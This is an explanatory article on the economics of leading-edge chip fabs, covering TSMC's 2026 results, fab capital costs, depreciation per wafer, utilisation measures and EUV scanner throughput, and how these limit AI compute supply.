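# The economics of leading-edge chip factories and the limits they set on AI compute

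## How a leading-edge fab makes an AI chip

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in a modern fab. The fab builds many copies of one circuit side by side on each wafer, and after the last step a saw cuts them apart. Each copy is called a die. The processors that train and run artificial intelligence come from a small number of fabs, most of them owned by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). A new one costs tens of billions of dollars.

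Engineers sort fabs by node, the generation of manufacturing process that a fab runs. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, which the press usually writes as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The number once referred to the length of a part of the transistor, the tiny switch from which digital circuits are built, but it is now a trade name that doesn't match the size of any feature on the chip. "Leading edge" means the newest one or two nodes in volume production, which at the end of 2026 are N3 and N2.

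The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. The number of working chips that come out also depends on how large each die is and how many dies have defects.

### One wafer, about seventy layers

According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab holds 1,200 production machines, each costing millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Three of the building's four levels support the fourth, the cleanroom, where production happens. Fans push filtered air through the cleanroom because a speck of dust is far larger than the features on a chip and can ruin a die. An automated transport system carries wafers between machines in sealed plastic pods.

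A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating similar steps for each one. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* lists deposition, photoresist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. The first five happen on the wafer, and packaging follows once the wafer is finished. Deposition coats the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or an insulator. The next three steps cut a pattern into that film. Imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, describes how one machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the wafer and a second shines light on it through a mask that carries the pattern. The light changes the resist where it lands. A chemical developer then washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. On some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well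 it conducts, which is the step ASML calls ionization. Between these steps, other machines clean and measure the wafer.

The mask works like a stencil. Intel's *global manufacturing* describes it as a piece of quartz six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick. Each layer with its own pattern needs a separate mask, and each chip design needs its own full set.

Fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The scanner produces it by hitting falling droplets of tin with a laser, and steers it with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it. The scanner exposes a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, moves the wafer, and exposes the next rectangle, repeating this dozens of times until it has covered the whole wafer. The size of the rectangle limits a single die to 858 square millimetres.

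Each new pattern has to line up with the ones below it. For example, one layer might be a set of parallel metal lines, the next a set of tiny holes filled with metal, and the one above that another set of lines running crosswise. A hole that misses its line breaks the circuit. The analyst Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, puts the tolerance between layers at about 3 nanometres, and dozens of other steps may separate one EUV exposure from the next.

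Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which use EUV. Intel also lists 70 masks for a die on its much older 14 nm node. EUV is probably part of the reason the count has not grown. Older scanners could not print the densest layers in a single exposure, so fabs split each of those layers over several masks and etched after each mask. EUV can remove some of that repetition, according to Newport's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a guide from an equipment supplier.

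Newport gives a total of more than 1,000 steps for nodes such as 7 nm, while Patel speaks loosely of thousands at 3 nm. The difference may depend on whether they count every cleaning and measurement. Each step adds time, cost and another chance of a defect that ruins the die.

The wafer therefore returns to the same groups of machines many times, rather than passing each machine once as a car does on an assembly line. At each return, other wafers at different stages of completion need the same machine. By Patel's figures, if an EUV scanner processes 75 wafers an hour, one exposure takes 48 seconds and all 20 take 16 minutes, out of the roughly three months the wafer spends in the fab.

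Patel assumes an EUV scanner is available about 90% of the time. With the same figures, it can make about 49,000 exposures in a 730-hour month, enough for about 2,500 wafers at 20 exposures each. A fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month would need around 20 EUV scanners, as well as older scanners for the other 50 layers and all the machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure.

### From dies to an AI accelerator

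Few companies do all of this themselves. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs its processors but owns no fabs. Companies that manufacture other firms' designs are called foundries, and TSMC is the largest. Samsung and Intel make their own chips and also offer foundry services. Memory comes from separate fabs, owned mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All of these fabs buy their scanners from ASML and much of their other equipment from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. According to Patel, Nvidia has become the biggest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

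An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that fills AI data centres, needs products from several of these firms. A foundry makes its logic dies, which do the arithmetic, at or near the leading edge. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, far too many to keep on the logic dies, so the processor has to read them from memory over and over. Ordinary memory on a circuit board would deliver them too slowly. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of very short wires.

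Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places them on one silicon base that carries the wiring between them. Keeping them close together matters because, Patel estimates, data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip but at only around one between separate chips. Packaging also gets around the scanner's limit on die size, because several dies on a shared base can behave much like one large die. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 results call, quotes the chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the size of the scanner's field. The company is developing versions nine and fourteen times the size of the field.

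The output of AI chips depends on more than one kind of fab. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm, and 170,000 of memory, or nearly three memory wafers for every logic wafer. This is one analyst's estimate for one product, and the numbers would differ for a chip with a different balance of memory and arithmetic. A shortage of HBM or CoWoS packaging can limit accelerator production even when the foundry has logic wafers to spare.

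### TSMC's third quarter of 2026

Leading-edge chipmaking is among the most financially successful kinds of manufacturing in the world. In the three months to the end of September, TSMC took in $46.72 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier, and its net income was NT$763.06 billion, or 51% of revenue (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, was 66.4%. Production therefore cost about $34 of every $100 that customers paid. That cost includes depreciation, the yearly charge for machines and buildings the company has already paid for. The margin was 1.3 percentage points lower than in the second quarter, and TSMC's finance chief attributed the drop to the start of large-scale production at N2.

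| TSMC, third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.72 billion |
| Gross margin | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 58.7% |
| Capital spending | $13.8 billion |
| Share of wafer revenue from N2 | 8% |
| Share of wafer revenue from N3 | 33% |
| Share of wafer revenue from 5 nm | 28% |
| Share of revenue from high-performance computing | 68% |
| Inventory | 82 days |

TSMC's high-performance computing category covers AI accelerators and other processors for servers and PCs, so AI alone accounts for less than the 68%. Smartphone chips brought in another 21%.

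TSMC could have sold more chips than it was able to make. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes Wei as saying in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply." By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC reached this view after checking its customers' finances and the power supply for their data centres, and sending its own staff to the United States to look. In late November a TSMC executive still described advanced capacity as short, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

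TSMC has an obvious interest in forecasting strong demand, and on the day of its October call investors were selling off Asian chip stocks over doubts about AI spending. But TSMC is investing its own money based on that forecast. It kept its 2026 budget for new plant and equipment at $60–64 billion and expects to spend considerably more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years.

These results are puzzling given how leading-edge fabs run. Wafers spend most of their time in queues. The 82 days of inventory in TSMC's accounts are a hint of this, because much of that stock is wafers partway through production, although the figure also covers raw materials and finished goods. The machines produce less than their rated speed would allow, and many of the largest dies are defective. In most industries, a plant like that would struggle to make money, and customers who could not get enough of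 its product would ask why the owner did not run it better.

### What "inefficient" can mean

Calling a fab inefficient can refer to any of four kinds of loss, and a fab can do well on one while doing badly on another.

One measure of a fab is how much capital it needs for each monthly wafer start, with lower being better. The owner pays for buildings and machines years before they earn anything back. TSMC's capital spending in the third quarter was about 30% of revenue, though most of that money went into capacity that will produce chips in later years.

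A fab loses machine time whenever a machine is broken, under maintenance, waiting for a wafer or running below its rated speed. An EUV scanner that is available 90% of the time loses about 73 hours a month. At 75 wafers an hour, that is nearly 5,500 exposures, enough for all the EUV work on about 270 wafers.

Wafers also lose time when they have to wait, which can happen even while every machine in the fab is busy. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer would take four weeks to go through a fab without waiting but actually takes twelve. The eight weeks of waiting delay the customer's chip, and the owner has to finance the unfinished wafer in the meantime.

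A fab also loses material when it scraps wafers or makes dies that do not work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 40 of them work, a third of the silicon is wasted. The silicon is cheap compared with the other inputs, but each bad die took as much machine time as a good one, so the fab loses that time and everything else that went into the die.

Reducing one of these losses often makes another worse, so no single percentage can measure how efficient a fab is. Starting more wafers reduces the machines' idle time but lengthens the queues in front of them. Spare machines shorten the queues but tie up more money. An extra inspection may catch a fault before it spoils hundreds of wafers, but it slightly delays the delivery of every wafer inspected.

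None of the four measures shows whether a fab is economically efficient. Economists call a production method efficient if no feasible change to it would bring more value than it cost. Fire engines stand idle for most of the day, but a city would be making a mistake if it sold half of them to raise their utilisation. Similarly, idle machines or waiting wafers in a fab may be waste, or they may be the cheapest way to get chips of a given quality by a given date. Telling which requires knowing what the alternative would cost.

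TSMC's gross margin is 66.4%, so its customers pay about three times what their chips cost to produce, and they want more chips than they can get. This doesn't necessarily mean the world has too few fabs, because the production cost in TSMC's accounts comes from existing plants. Additional wafers would have to come partly from new plants, built at today's prices for machines and construction, to meet demand that their owners can only guess at.

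## What a fab costs and how that becomes the cost of a wafer

The owner of a fab pays most of its cost before selling a wafer. This capital cost covers the land, the buildings and the production machines, which the industry calls tools. The owner then pays ongoing operating costs for materials, labour, energy and maintenance.

Accountants divide the price of each asset in a fab by the number of years the company expects to use it, and count one share as an expense each year. This expense, called depreciation, lowers reported profit without using any cash. If the company counted the whole fab as an expense in the year it paid for it, it would report an enormous loss that year and misleadingly high profits afterwards.

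Capital spending is the cash a company pays for buildings and tools in a given period. Capital intensity is that spending divided by revenue in the same period. TSMC's 2025 accounts show capital spending of NT$1,272 billion on revenue of NT$3,809 billion, a capital intensity of 33%. Depreciation was NT$680 billion, or 18% of revenue. Spending exceeds depreciation because TSMC is growing and because depreciation starts only once an asset is ready for use. At the end of 2025, the company had NT$1.52 trillion (about $49 billion) in buildings under construction and tools still being installed, which it had not begun to depreciate.

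For 2026, the fourth-quarter forecast that Nordqvist reports, $52.3–54.3 billion, would bring the year's revenue to about $176 billion.

| TSMC | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $122 billion | about $176 billion |
| Capital spending | $41 billion | $60–64 billion |
| Capital intensity | 33% | 34–36% |

TSMC is raising its capital spending by about half in a single year, but capital spending as a share of revenue has barely changed because revenue is growing almost as fast. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts that share at around 30% over the previous three years. The 2026 share could still be lower, because TSMC may not spend its full budget. 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* reports that it spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last three to reach the budget.

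TSMC has assigned 70–80% of this budget to advanced processes, about 10% to specialty chips, and the rest to packaging, testing, mask making and other items, its finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### Buildings and tools

Most of a fab's capital cost is tools. TSMC's land, buildings and equipment in use at the end of 2025 had originally cost NT$7.57 trillion. Tools made up 82% of that, and buildings, which TSMC counts as including cleanrooms and electrical equipment, made up 16%. These shares cover fabs of every age. Buildings take a larger share in a year of heavy construction, because they have to be there before the tools can go in. They accounted for 35% of the cost of the buildings and tools that TSMC added in 2025.

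If spending follows the long-run shares, a $30 billion fab would have about $25 billion of tools and $5 billion of buildings, cleanroom and utilities.

The number of scanners gives a rough estimate of lithography's share of the tool bill. BCG, a consulting firm, put the price of an EUV scanner at more than $150 million in 2023, so the 20 or so that Patel's figures imply for 50,000 wafer starts per month would cost at least $3 billion. If an older scanner, used for the other 50 layers, costs half as much and works three times as fast, the fab would need 17 of them, for another $1.3 billion. Lithography would then cost a bit over $4 billion, or about a sixth of the tool bill. The true share is probably higher, because $150 million was a minimum price and this estimate leaves out the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it.

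The rest of the tool budget pays for equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning, polishing, implanting charged atoms and measurement. Deposition and etching probably take the largest share, because nearly every layer needs both.

### Why each node costs more

The analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, TSMC's next process after N2. That is an increase of 75–88% over two generations.

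Other figures roughly support this estimate but don't confirm it. BCG estimated in 2023 that a fab for 2 nm or below, finished in 2026, would cost $35–43 billion to build and run over its first ten years, 33–66% more than a fab cost at the time. If $28–30 billion of that were capital cost, only $5–15 billion would be left to run the fab for a decade. That seems too little for 50,000 leading-edge wafers a month, so BCG may have assumed a smaller fab. C.C. Wei said in July 2026 that another $100 billion in Arizona would probably pay for four or more fabs, or at most $25 billion each. But some of those are packaging plants, and he did not give their capacity. A reasonable working figure for an N2 fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month is $30 billion, though it could be wrong by several billion.

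Newer chips need more steps, which is one reason for the increase. BCG found that the number of mask layers has historically grown by 5–15% from one major node to the next. Two such increases would add 10–32%, well short of the 75–88% increase, so the equipment needed for each layer must also have become more expensive. EUV is one cause, because its exposures require far more expensive machines.

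The transistor has changed too. Through N3, TSMC built transistors around a thin upright fin of silicon. At N2, the current flows through stacked horizontal sheets, each completely surrounded by the gate, which switches the current on and off. This structure requires new kinds of deposition and etching. A16 will also move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which adds more steps.

These changes make it harder to reuse old tools. Bajarin estimates that chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment at the last major transition, and that the rate is falling sharply at the newest nodes. TSMC is adding N3 capacity in Taiwan partly by converting tools it bought for N5, which costs much less than equipping a new fab but reduces its N5 capacity.

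BCG reported that US construction prices had risen by 6% a year since 2021, and it expected fab construction to remain especially costly because few firms know how to do it. It also expected new EUV scanners, which cost about twice as much as the previous generation, to be a main cause of higher costs by 2026. TSMC has so far avoided that expense. According to 张, Wei plans to adopt the new scanners in 2030, when he expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

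An old rule of thumb, Rock's law, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. It carries the name of Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, and some people call it Moore's second law. Written as a formula, with C₀ as the cost today and t as the number of years from now:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/4)

Costs have recently risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. N5 entered volume production in 2020 and N2 about five and a half years later, in late 2025. Over that period, Rock's law would have raised the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month from $16 billion to about $41 billion. Bajarin's figure of $28–30 billion implies a doubling every six to seven years. A longer comparison gives a similar result. A large fab cost about $14 billion in 2015, and doubling every four years would have brought that to $94 billion by 2026. This comparison is rougher because the law refers to the cost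 of a whole fab, which also depends on the fab's size.

For decades a more expensive fab could make cheaper chips, because each node fitted many more transistors on a wafer. Bajarin estimates that this is no longer true for large AI chips. In his model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and around $11 at A16. He is more certain that the cost rises than he is of the exact amounts. AI companies still buy the newer chips because those chips do more computation for the same electricity.

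### From a $30 billion fab to a $14,000 wafer

The depreciation on each wafer depends on the capital cost K, the number of years L over which the owner spreads it, and the number of wafers W that the fab makes in a year:

depreciation per wafer = K / (L × W)

TSMC depreciates its tools over five years. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month makes 600,000 a year at full load, so a $30 billion fab would have $30 billion / (5 × 600,000) = $10,000 of depreciation per wafer. The same calculation gives about $5,300 for a $16 billion fab at N5. Both figures assume a full fab. At half load, depreciation per wafer would double.

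Buildings last longer than tools. TSMC depreciates its main plant buildings over 20 years, and cleanrooms and electrical equipment over ten. Suppose the $5 billion for buildings consists of $2 billion for the structure and $3 billion for the cleanroom and utilities. Yearly depreciation is then $5 billion for tools, $0.3 billion for the cleanroom and utilities, and $0.1 billion for the structure. The total is $5.4 billion a year, or $9,000 per wafer.

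Operating costs add to depreciation, which made up 42% of TSMC's production costs in 2025. Labour made up 15%, and the remaining 43% was mostly materials, energy, maintenance and outside services. According to TSMC's *Operating Results Review*, the company shipped 15.0 million wafers that year, counting smaller wafers in proportion to their area. Costs per wafer averaged about $1,400 for depreciation, $500 for labour and $1,400 for everything else.

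An N2 wafer costs more to process than this average, which includes old processes with far fewer layers. BCG expects materials, electricity and water use to grow with the number of steps, and maintenance to grow with the complexity of the tools. It expects labour costs to stay fairly stable because leading-edge fabs are already highly automated. If labour and other costs for an N2 wafer are two to three times the $1,900 average, its operating cost is around $5,000. This guess could easily be off by $1,000 or more. Adding $9,000 of depreciation gives a production cost of about $14,000.

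TSMC does not publish its prices, but 董, in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, reported in August 2026 that N2 wafers start at about $30,000, 10–20% more than N3 wafers. That puts N3 at roughly $25,000–27,000. An N2 wafer that costs $14,000 to make and sells for $30,000 has a gross margin of 53%. TSMC is earning less than that for now because it is still filling its N2 fabs. It expected N2 to lower its overall gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, even though the node made up a small part of its sales.

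N3 is more profitable than N2. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief expected N3's margin to pass the company's average in the second half of the year. To reach that average of about 66% at a price of $25,000–27,000, an N3 wafer would have to cost around $9,000 or less to make. N3 fabs were cheaper to build than N2 fabs, and some of their tools came from N5 lines and may already be fully depreciated.

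Prices are rising faster than these costs. 董 cites analysts who say TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15% in mid-2026 and plans another 5–10% on N2, N3 and N5 by early 2027. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes a further reported charge of 10–15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that some customers might also have to pay in advance. A 10% rise on a $30,000 wafer brings in another $3,000 with no change to the fab.

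Depreciation also leaves out the cost of tying up money. An investor who puts $30 billion into a fab gives up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. If the investor needs a return of r per year and wants the money back in equal yearly payments over L years, each payment has to be:

payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

TSMC used a discount rate of 9.5% when it valued future cash flows for its 2025 accounts. At that rate, recovering $30 billion over five years takes $7.8 billion a year, or $13,000 per wafer, compared with $10,000 under simple depreciation. If the fab keeps earning for ten years, the cost per wafer drops to about $8,000. How long a fab stays useful therefore matters at least as much to its owner as the price of the tools. These figures leave out the years of construction, when the money earns nothing.

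### What changes in year six

In this example, the tools are fully depreciated after five years but still work. In the sixth year, the fab's recorded cost of making the same wafer on them falls by 60%.

| Cost per wafer at full load | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of tools | $8,333 | $0 |
| Depreciation of cleanroom and utilities | $500 | $500 |
| Depreciation of building structure | $167 | $167 |
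| Materials, labour, energy and maintenance | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $14,000 | $5,667 |

This is a simplification, because a real fab keeps buying replacements and upgrades. But TSMC does run a lot of old equipment. The tools on its books at the end of 2025 had originally cost NT$6.24 trillion. Depreciating all of them over five years would mean a yearly charge of about NT$1.2 trillion. The actual charge was NT$590 billion, so about half of the tools, by original cost, were already fully depreciated. When an analyst asked what would happen to N3 once its equipment was fully depreciated, TSMC's finance chief said margins at that stage "are generally very high."

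The reported cost per wafer falls in year six because the owner has finished depreciating tools that it bought years earlier. The fab still uses the same amount of electricity and chemicals, takes as long to process each wafer and produces as many defects. For the same reason, a new fab with a reported cost of $14,000 per wafer is not necessarily less efficient than an old one with a reported cost of $5,667. Judging their efficiency requires comparing the machines, materials and time that each uses, and the value of the chips that it makes.

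The choice of depreciation period also changes the reported cost. In January 2023 Intel lengthened the expected life of some of its production equipment, from five years to eight according to the journalist Shaver. Intel expected the change to cut its 2023 depreciation by about $4.2 billion and raise gross profit by about $2.6 billion. The same change would lower the reported cost of a wafer in the $30 billion fab by more than $3,000 for the first five years and raise it for the next three. Intel's and TSMC's gross margins therefore differ partly because the companies depreciate equipment over different periods. Eight years may well be the more realistic lifetime, given how many of TSMC's tools last longer than five.

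Accounts can also make an old fab look cheaper than it is, because they leave out that its tools might be worth more on another production line and its floor space might have a better use. TSMC is closing two old fabs that make chips on smaller wafers, and plans to use the space to support leading-edge production. These fabs may have little depreciation left, but they take up space that TSMC could use for something more valuable.

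Old nodes are cheap mainly because their fabs have little left to depreciate. Once the tools are in place, it makes sense to keep running them as long as wafers sell for more than their operating cost and the tools and space have no better use. Competition between such fabs can push prices well below what a new fab would need to charge. Suppose a new fab for an old node costs $6 billion and makes 50,000 wafers a month. If each wafer carries $2,000 of depreciation and $1,500 of operating cost, the fab must charge at least $3,500 to cover its costs. If established fabs with the same operating cost sell wafers at $2,500, they make $1,000 on each one before any remaining depreciation, while the new fab would lose $1,000 at that price.

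This is why companies rarely build new capacity for ordinary chips at old nodes. Wei said in July that demand for most of these was "not that strong." TSMC is still adding older-node capacity for image sensors in Japan and car chips in Germany, where it expects better prices. The Japanese fab costs less than an ordinary new one because of a government subsidy, which BCG lists as $3.5 billion, and because TSMC has been moving fully depreciated equipment there from Taiwan, according to TechSoda.

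TSMC has usually stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its planned size. N3, which began volume production in late 2022, is an exception. AI companies want so many N3 chips that TSMC is building several more N3 fabs, with new tools that it will have to depreciate from the start.

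## What it means to use a fab's capacity fully

The $10,000 of depreciation per wafer was calculated for a full fab. Whether a fab is full depends on how fullness is measured, and the industry uses "utilisation" for three different measures.

Fab loading is the number of wafers a fab starts divided by its nameplate capacity, the number its owner planned for it to handle. A fab with a nameplate capacity of 50,000 wafers a month that starts 40,000 has a loading of 80%. The utilisation rate for a whole company or node is usually its loading.

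Tool utilisation is the share of available time that a machine, or a group of similar machines, spends processing wafers. Time under repair does not count as available.

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is stricter. It divides a machine's good output by what it would have produced at rated speed, running every hour without a stop or a defect. SEMI, the industry's trade association, defines it in its E79 standard. In simplified form:

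OEE = availability × tool utilisation × speed × quality

Availability is the share of all hours in which the machine can work. Speed is how fast it actually runs as a share of its rated speed, and quality is the share of its output that has no defects.

### A full fab with idle machines

To find a fab's nameplate capacity, planners work out how many wafers each group of machines can handle in a month:

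wafers per month = (N × 730 × A × U × S) / V

N is the number of machines, 730 the hours in a month, A their availability, U the highest tool utilisation the owner plans for, S the wafers each machine processes per hour, and V the number of times each wafer visits the group. For example, 200 etching machines with 85% availability and a planned utilisation of 90% can handle about 60,000 wafers a month if each machine processes 27 wafers an hour and each wafer visits the group 50 times.

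The fab can't start more wafers than its most limited tool group can handle. That group is the bottleneck, and its limit is the fab's nameplate capacity. The table shows an invented fab whose bottleneck is its scanners. Each group's limit is calculated at 90% tool utilisation, and no machine in the example causes defects.

| At 50,000 wafer starts per month | Scanners | Etching machines | Measuring machines |
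|---|---|---|---|
| Most wafers the group can handle | 50,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Availability | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Tool utilisation | 90% | 75% | 56% |
| Speed compared with rating | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| OEE | 65% | 54% | 48% |

This fab's loading is 100%, yet on an average day each scanner is in working order but idle for about two hours, each etching machine for five, and each measuring machine for ten.

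If wafers sell for $30,000 each, getting 1% more out of the scanners adds 500 wafers and $15 million of sales a month, while the same improvement in the etching machines adds nothing. It therefore makes sense to buy enough of the cheaper machines that they never hold up the scanners.

Nameplate capacity also changes with what the fab makes. If a new chip needs 25 exposures on the bottleneck scanners instead of 20, the same fab can start only 40,000 wafers a month. For example, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the version of TSMC's N3 that most customers adopted needs far fewer EUV layers than the original, so a given set of scanners can make more wafers of it.

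High tool utilisation can be a bad sign. *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics*, from INFICON, a supplier of fab instruments and software, gives the example of a machine that is down for 10% of the week, which leaves 151.2 usable hours. If it processes wafers for 130 of those hours, its utilisation is 86%. If it is instead down for 20% of the week but still processes wafers for 130 hours, its utilisation rises to 97%. Its output is unchanged, but its spare time falls from 21.2 hours a week to 4.4.

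INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* advises fabs not to aim for 100% utilization. A machine will sometimes stand idle for a few minutes because nobody loads it during a shift change, or because a breakdown earlier in the line has left it without wafers. A machine with no slack cannot catch up afterwards, so queues grow.

### The cost of an underloaded fab

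Low loading is expensive because most of a fab's costs stay the same when it makes fewer wafers. Let F be the fixed cost per wafer at full load, v the cost of the materials and energy that each extra wafer uses, and q the loading. Then:

cost per wafer = F / q + v

In the example of the $30 billion fab, suppose that $2,000 of the $5,000 operating cost per wafer is fixed, because the fab has to pay its staff and run the cleanroom whatever its output, and that the other $3,000 varies. Adding the $10,000 of depreciation to the fixed $2,000 makes F $12,000. The table shows the gross margin at $30,000, the price TSMC reportedly charges for N2, and at $18,000, an invented price for a weaker competitor.

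| Loading | Depreciation per wafer | Production cost per wafer | Gross margin at $30,000 | Gross margin at $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $15,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 85% | $11,800 | $17,100 | 43% | 5% |
| 70% | $14,300 | $20,100 | 33% | −12% |
| 50% | $20,000 | $27,000 | 10% | −50% |

The fab breaks even when its cost per wafer equals the price P:

break-even loading = F / (P − v)

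The break-even loading is 44% at $30,000 a wafer and 80% at $18,000. These figures cover only production costs, so a company that also has to pay for research needs a higher loading.

TSMC's results in the 2023 downturn fit this pattern. Its wafer shipments fell by 22%, from 15.3 million to 12.0 million, and its gross margin fell by 5.2 percentage points, from 59.6% to 54.4%. In the example, a similar drop from full load would lower gross margin by about 11 percentage points. TSMC's margin probably fell less because it raised prices and because much of its equipment was already fully depreciated.

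The recent AI boom has had the opposite effect. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a gross margin of 62.3% for the last quarter of 2025, up 2.8 points. TSMC reported 66.2% for the first quarter of 2026 and 67.7% for the second. Each time, the company listed higher utilisation and cost savings among the causes, but it did not say how much each contributed.

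Unlike TSMC, Samsung's foundry business has run well below capacity. Longport's *Samsung Foundry Capacity Utilization Rate Expected to Reach 100% This Year* puts its utilization below 50% for long periods since 2024. Sohail's *Samsung foundry business operating rate climbs to 60 percent* gives 50% for the second half of 2025 and 60% soon afterwards. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Eyes 2H26 Full Utilization* (2026), utilization was 70–80% by August 2026, and Samsung hoped to fill its fabs by the end of the year.

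DIGITIMES reports that the business needs to use more than 80% of its capacity to break even, and its losses are consistent with that. DIGITIMES estimates a loss of about 1 trillion won for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce puts the second-quarter loss at about 600 billion won, although that figure includes Samsung's chip design division.

Filling its fabs may not be enough to make Samsung's foundry business profitable. Han Jin-man, who runs the business, expects it to keep losing money in 2026 and 2027, partly because of immature technology and low-profit contracts, according to SBS Star's *Samsung's Han Jin-man Expects Foundry Turnaround by 2028, Vows to Recover Competitiveness*. A foundry with idle capacity has a strong incentive to sign such contracts, because any order above $3,000 a wafer in the example reduces its losses. But those contracts also raise the share of capacity it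 must fill to break even.

Underfilled factories explain only part of the $7.0 billion that Intel's foundry division lost in 2023, because the division was also paying to develop several new processes at once. Its revenue that year was $18.9 billion, most of which came from making Intel's own chips.

### Where a machine's week goes

Fabs need a common way of recording time to compare machines. SEMI's E10 standard sorts all of a machine's time into six states: production, standby, engineering work, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime, and time when the fab does not plan to run the machine. Leading-edge fabs run day and night, so the last state usually takes up little time.

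The table follows one of the etching machines from the earlier example through a week.

| Use of the week | Hours |
|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 9 |
| Breakdowns and repairs | 8 |
| Setups and test wafers | 5 |
| Engineering experiments | 3 |
| Standby, in working order but idle | 36 |
| Output lost to running below rated speed | 16 |
| Equivalent hours of good output at rated speed | 91 |
| Total | 168 |

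The machine's overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is 91/168, or 54%. A setup prepares the machine for a different kind of wafer. The fab also runs test wafers, which it does not sell, to check that the machine is working properly, for example after maintenance. The time they take counts as a loss in OEE, but without them a fault could ruin many wafers before anyone noticed.

Two fabs can report different availability for identical machines. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends counting a machine as down whenever production could not have used it, even if engineers were working on it. A fab that records some of that time as engineering work will seem to have more reliable machines.

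Fabs rarely publish OEE, but BCG has compared the performance of several. In many process areas, the leading companies' uptime was at least 10% higher than that of the laggards. For lithography at older nodes, the gap was more than 20%. BCG blames poor maintenance schedules, missing spare parts and procedures that vary between teams.

Some losses came from the way fabs set up their machines. In one group of etching machines, a poor arrangement of the processing chambers cut utilisation by 5% and output by more than 50,000 wafers a year. This implies that the group handled about a million wafers a year, so either the fab was very large or BCG counted a wafer again each time it returned to the machines. A badly configured group of deposition machines lost more than 10,000 wafers a year. BCG sells advice on this kind of problem, and its figures show the difference between good and bad fabs rather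 than how close the best ones are to their limits.

### Why a 230-wafer scanner may average 75

EUV scanners have an especially large gap between rated and actual output. ASML raised the rating of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. For planning, Patel assumes about 75 wafers an hour and 90% availability, which averages 68 an hour including downtime.

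Much of the gap comes from the conditions under which ASML rates its scanners. *EUV Industrialization*, an ASML presentation (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), lists these as 96 full-sized fields on each wafer, a clean collector mirror, and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

The dose is the amount of light that reaches each part of the wafer. A scanner needs more time to expose the resist at a higher dose. ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30. That is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer, so each extra 10 millijoules takes about 5.5 seconds. Working back to a dose of zero leaves about 10 seconds for loading, aligning and moving the wafer. At 60 millijoules, the same machine would need 43 seconds per wafer and expose only 83 wafers an hour.

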